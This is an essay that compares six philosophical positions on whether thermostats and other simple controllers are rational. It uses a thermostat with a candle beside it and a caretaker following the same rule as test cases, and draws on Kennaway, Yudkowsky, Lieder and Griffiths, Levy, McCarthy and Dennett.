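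According to Weinberger, the more important thing the governor does is match the supply of steam to the load. Many bodily processes look similar. Body temperature and blood pressure change with sleep and exercise, and some responses begin before they are needed, as when insulin rises before a meal. Peter Sterling and others call this kind of regulation allostasis. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argued in 2024 that the founders of the theory of homeostasis already understood regulation in this broader way, and that cybernetics later narrowed it to feedback around a set point.

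This work analyses possible mechanisms and reports no new measurements of organisms. It shows that a steady body temperature is weak evidence for any particular controller. Anticipation does not clearly favour a Bayesian controller either. Weinberger doubts that allostasis always requires sensing a disturbance in advance, since a regulator may "predict" only in the sense that its settings suit its usual conditions. A fixed rule that released insulin at the smell of food would also act before the meal, and would keep doing so even if the meal never came.

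## Do controllers count as rational?

A rule that releases insulin for a meal that never comes has failed, but it is less clear that it is irrational. At least six positions on rationality bear on fixed rules like this one, and they give different verdicts on three cases:

- A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and the room stays in that range.
- The candle from Kennaway's puzzle stands beside the same thermostat, so the room stays between 15 and 16.
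- A caretaker does the thermostat's job by hand, using a wall thermometer and the same two numbers. The caretaker learns that a candle is warming the thermometer by five degrees, but keeps to the rule.

The room is equally cold in the last two cases. The difference is that the caretaker knows why.

### No reasoning, or someone else's

Kennaway called controllers arational. An agent can change its beliefs in response to evidence, and it can weigh a reason and reject it, but a thermostat can do neither. If the weather is hotter than its setting, it fails to control the room's temperature and carries on as before. On this view, the candle makes the thermostat ineffective but not unreasonable, and only the caretaker has reasoned badly.

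But Kennaway also thought that everything a brain does is done by control systems. The caretaker would then be made of the same kind of parts as the thermostat, so being a control system can't be what makes something arational. Kennaway's position needs a further account of which arrangements of controllers have beliefs and reasons, because without one it gives a clear answer for a thermostat but not for a bee.

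Kennaway's main opponent in the 2009 exchange over designers held that a thermostat is rational indirectly, because it follows rules that a rational process produced. On this view, the thermostat in the candle case is rational if its designer had no reason to expect candles, but not if the designer was supplying a chapel. The caretaker also inherited a sensible rule, but now has evidence that its author lacked, so the author's reasoning no longer supports following it.

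Under this position, one of two identical thermostats can be rational while the other is not, if the first had its thresholds set by calculation and the second got the same thresholds through a misprint. The opponent accepted this and was willing to call a thermostat's success arational if its rule really had arisen without reasoning. But then "rational" describes the device's history, so nobody can tell whether a device is rational by examining it.

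### A law instead of a recipe

The reader who brought up ball-catching in reply to Kennaway treated Bayes as a standard for results. In this reader's view, people can use any method to decide, but the results should come as close as possible to those of an ideal Bayesian with the same information.

Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) develops this idea with the example of a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, even if no walker can find it. A person with a poor memory may do best to walk with one hand on the left wall. The shortest path is a fact about the maze, while the left-hand rule is a tool for getting through it. Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' rule is like the shortest path because it limits how well any method can do, including methods that don't use it. He also compares it to the limit that thermodynamics sets on the efficiency of heat engines.

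A small example shows what such a limit looks like. Suppose the evidence makes an open window 69% probable. Someone states a probability q and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if a window is open, or q² if the windows are shut. The expected penalty is

0.69·(1 − q)² + 0.31·q² = 0.214 + (q − 0.69)²

No way of choosing q, whether by calculation, habit or guesswork, can bring this below 0.214.

A thermostat doesn't state probabilities, but we can compare its results with the best that anyone could achieve from the same readings. Suppose a candle near the thermostat makes it read five degrees too high. If the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, the thermostat gets exactly the same readings on a 10-degree night with the candle as on a 15-degree night without it. Once the candle has been burning for a while, no reasoner could tell the two situations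 apart from the current readings alone. But when someone first lights the candle, the reading climbs although the heating is off. An agent with a memory and a hypothesis about candles could use that clue, but the thermostat stores only whether the heater is on or off, so it does worse than its readings would have allowed.

The caretaker falls further short, because the caretaker was told about the candle. But Yudkowsky's maze also shows that it can be wise to keep to a rule after learning something new. If the maze's owner truthfully says that the next right turn is on the shortest path, a walker who is following the left wall should still turn left, because leaving the wall once could mean circling a separate block of walls forever. The caretaker has no such reason to keep to the rule, since adding five to both numbers is easy and safe.

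David Chapman, a critic of this kind of view whom Yudkowsky quotes, doubts that a standard nobody can meet, even in principle, is a good thing. Yudkowsky replies that the shortest path exists whether or not anyone can find it, and that knowing it exists may inspire someone to write a better mapping app. That seems right, but it leaves a problem that matters more for controllers. A maze has one shortest path, whereas the best policy for a heater depends on a prior and a cost function, and a thermostat comes with neither. The observer has to supply them, and an observer who gives candles zero probability will find no fault with the second thermostat.

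The standard also applies equally to everything. The penalty formula holds even for a stopped clock, without making the clock a reasoner. Someone who takes this position can say how good a thermostat's results are without saying whether the thermostat is rational.

### Fit with the surroundings

Other theorists tie rationality to the conditions in which a rule operates. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. One of his examples was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) recount in *Resource-rational analysis* that Simon's ideas inspired the theory of ecological rationality, which Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed. According to that theory, people make good use of simple rules that exploit the structure of natural environments. These rules typically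 ignore most of the available information and require far less computation than working out expected utilities.

This position explains why the rule for catching a fly ball proposed by Chapman (the physicist, not Yudkowsky's critic) seems sensible even though it leaves out speed, wind and gravity. On the same view, the thermostat's rule, "on at 20, off at 21", is rational only while the sensor is as warm as the room, which is no longer true once someone lights the candle.

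But the caretaker's rule fits the room exactly as badly as the thermostat's, so a verdict based only on fit must be the same for both, and it misses what is wrong with the caretaker. A defender can add that people have many rules and that the caretaker failed to switch to a better one. The theory then needs a standard for choosing between rules. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a separate rule for every situation would require too many resources, partly because it is difficult to select the right one.

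### The best program for a limited machine

In 1995, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard of rationality that accounts for a machine's limits. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. A machine can always meet this standard, unlike the ideal Bayesian's. A related puzzle led Ortega to consider limited computational resources. Spiders' ability to build webs and ants' ability to find food seem inexplicable if rational action takes as much computation as expected utility theory implies.

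Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people and call it resource rationality. In their definition, the best rule h for a decision is the one that maximizes

(expected utility of the result) − (expected cost of running h)

where h can be any rule that the person's brain is able to carry out. The cost includes time and attention that the person could have used for something else.

Suppose checking for candles each evening takes the caretaker one unit of effort. Someone leaves a candle by the thermometer on one evening in 200, and a cold night is as bad as losing 50 units. Checking prevents an average loss of 50/200 = 0.25 units per evening, which is less than the effort it takes, so the best rule is not to check. But once the caretaker knows about the candle, correcting for it prevents a loss of 50 units with almost no effort. The same rule is therefore rational in the morning and irrational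 in the evening, although the caretaker's brain hasn't changed.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually found the best rule already, so people don't work it out for themselves. Their position is close to the view that a thermostat is rational through its designer, except that they judge a rule by how well it performs, whether someone designed it or it arose by accident.

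A thermostat's hardware consists of a sensor, a relay and one bit of memory, so the only real choice is where to set its two thresholds. Thresholds of 20 and 21 degrees may be best for houses in general, but 25 and 26 are best for a house where a candle always burns beside the thermostat. Whether the thermostat beside the candle is rational therefore depends on what we count as its environment. Lieder and Griffiths face the same question about people, and propose judging a rule by the information that experience and evolution have supplied about the environment, rather than by the actual environment. By that test, the thermostat beside the candle is still rational, but the caretaker isn't.

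In a commentary published with the article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complain that a theorist who looks hard enough can always find some limit that makes an error look optimal. Their main counterexample is memory. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and people can train themselves to remember far more than usual, so ordinary forgetting can't simply reflect what neurons can do. In another commentary, Cvetomir Dimov notes that many applications of the theory depend very little on measured limits of the mind, because psychologists have been slow to measure them. This is less of a problem for a thermostat, because its limits are easy to find by taking it apart.

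### Does a Bayesian model show that its subject is rational?

Many psychologists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2023) argues that the success of these models would not show that people are rational by the Bayesian standard. He distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns finding out what is true, from instrumental rationality, which concerns achieving one's aims. Bayes' rule is a standard of epistemic rationality. But exact Bayesian calculation is usually too hard for a brain, so recent models assume that the brain uses a shortcut. Levy argues that the standard requires following Bayes' rule, and that a shortcut can violate it badly.

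Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In a model by Battaglia and colleagues (2013), people run a rough simulation of the tower in their heads a few times, with some uncertainty about where the blocks are, and see how often it falls. The researchers estimated that people's answers are consistent with three to seven simulations, far fewer than a physicist would accept.

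Running so few simulations can lead to plain errors. Suppose a tower has a 60% chance of falling, and a 50% chance of falling with the red blocks landing in front of the blue ones. Someone who runs three simulations for each question will rate the second event as more probable than the first about a quarter of the time, even though the second can't happen without the first. With 100 simulations for each question, this would happen about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found that people do make this kind of error, the conjunction fallacy, when they judge physical scenes. Defenders of the simulation model proposed instead that people make the error because they sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy replies that it is still a fallacy, even if they are right about the cause.

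One could defend the claim by saying that people are approximately rational. Levy thinks "approximation" normally implies that someone is deliberately accepting an answer that is easier to compute, that the method comes close to the right answer, or both. An engineer who runs thousands of simulations meets both conditions. The people in these models usually meet neither, because they aren't choosing a shortcut and a handful of simulations may not come close. Levy thinks it is a mistake to move from "this model contains an approximation to Bayesian inference" to "the mind approximates Bayesian inference", because a mind "simply works as it does".

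The other response is to change the standard to resource rationality. Levy objects that this changes the question, since making the best use of limited resources is a matter of instrumental rationality. If the proposal is only to judge everyday thinking more leniently, the Bayesian standard survives for purposes such as science. If it is to replace that standard, Levy suspects that it confuses finding the truth with getting what one wants. Lieder and Griffiths are inconsistent, describing resource rationality at one point as a method for building models and not as a new norm, but later as "a more realistic normative standard". Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds it convincing as a method but not as a norm.

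Levy's argument succeeds against anyone who infers rationality from the success of a model that relies on shortcuts, but it has a strange consequence for controllers. If the rod controller's assumptions about drift and noise are correct, its stored number matches the Bayesian estimate exactly. It then does better than a person looking at a tower of blocks, if both are judged only by how closely their numbers follow Bayes' rule. Anyone who finds this absurd must think that epistemic rationality requires more than the right numbers, and the obvious further requirement is having beliefs.

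### Belief as a way of predicting

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, says that thermostats have beliefs. He considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

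McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that the example was partly a provocation. But the beliefs can help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs at his house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold upstairs, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to stop the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. McCarthy suggested adding beliefs about the temperature itself for cases where the thermometer may be wrong. The thermostat beside the candle then believes that the room is at 20 degrees when it is at 15, and acts sensibly on that false belief.

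The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. His only test for whether something is a true believer is whether we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively in this way. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, explains that there are other stances, such as the design stance, from which we predict what a computer will do by assuming that it does what its designer intended. We use the intentional stance when none of the others would work as well.

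By that comparison, a thermostat is a poor candidate. "It closes the switch at 20 degrees" predicts as much as any explanation in terms of belief, and it is shorter. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a related test. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only these actions, but "it wants food" does. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case, so an explanation in terms of beliefs isn't needed to unite them. McCarthy's best reply is that thermostats as a class use many different mechanisms, while the beliefs stay the same across them.

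John Searle, another philosopher, once asked McCarthy what beliefs a thermostat had, and received the three-part answer. Futility Closet's *hot air 2* (2024) recounts Searle's objection that a mind has more than a formal structure, because its states have content, which means something to whoever has them. McCarthy had partly conceded this by writing that a thermostat needn't understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that sentence belongs to our language. But if content makes no difference to anything the thermostat does, Searle and McCarthy can agree about everything they observe it doing and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

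The caretaker is the hardest case for the intentional stance. Someone who knows that the room is at 15 degrees and wants it at 20 ought to turn up the heating, but the caretaker doesn't. We can fix the prediction by supposing that the caretaker mainly wants something else, perhaps to obey a written instruction or to save fuel. But the new desire should also make a prediction we can test. If obedience is the explanation, the caretaker will change the thresholds as soon as the instruction changes.

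### Which disagreements predict anything?

The six positions give these verdicts, if the caretaker has no hidden reason for keeping to the rule:

| What makes something rational | Working thermostat | Thermostat beside the candle | Caretaker who knows about the candle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having beliefs and reasons of its own | Neither rational nor irrational | Neither | Irrational |
| Following a rule that came from good reasoning | Rational | Depends on what the designer should have expected | Irrational |
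| Results close to an ideal Bayesian's | Good | Poor, unless the prior excludes candles | Poor |
| A rule that fits the environment | Rational | Not rational | Not rational |
| The best program for the machine | Rational, if no thresholds do better | Rational for houses in general, but not for this one | Irrational |
| Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict | Rational | Rational, with a false belief | Irrational, or has some other aim |

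The disagreement about whether the working thermostat is rational is almost entirely about words. All six sides expect the room to stay between 20 and 21 degrees, and would expect the same parts inside the thermostat. Without the word "rational", each side makes a different claim, and all of these claims can be true together. For example, the thermostat may have no beliefs, even though someone chose its rule well and the rule suits the house.

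With the candle, the sides still agree about the temperature, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who asks about the designer will look at what the designer assumed. Someone who asks about fit will move the candle, and someone who asks about the machine's limits may install a second sensor. A householder could try all three, since they don't conflict.

The positions start to make different predictions when we apply them to people and animals whose mechanisms we don't know. Resource rationality predicts that people will change their rule when thinking becomes easier or harder. If a gadget made it effortless to check for candles, a resource-rational caretaker would start to check, while one with a fixed habit would not. This prediction tests resource rationality only if researchers specify the demands of checking and the caretaker's limits before they see the behaviour. Otherwise,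 they can explain a caretaker who never checks by adding another demand.

The intentional stance can also be tested on new situations. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, an online discussion of the stance, suggests requiring it to predict behaviour in conditions unlike those already observed. It adds that a description able to do this should match the causes inside the system as closely as possible. For instance, we could tell the caretaker that the candle has gone out, while keeping the thermometer's reading the same. If the caretaker had been adding five degrees to both thresholds, this news alone should make them stop, but a thermostat can't receive it.

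The dispute about approximation is also partly factual. If people judge towers by running a few simulations, giving them more time should let them run more and make the conjunction fallacy rarer. If they simulate only part of the scene, extra time may not help. But neither result would settle whether running three simulations counts as "approximately rational".

Levy's dispute with the defenders of resource rationality differs from the others because it concerns how people ought to think. No experiment can decide it, but the answer affects what people do. A fielder or a caretaker can reasonably settle for a quick method that usually works. Levy gives science as an example of where this isn't enough. An engineer who tested a bridge design with three simulations could not defend the result by saying that people judge towers the same way.
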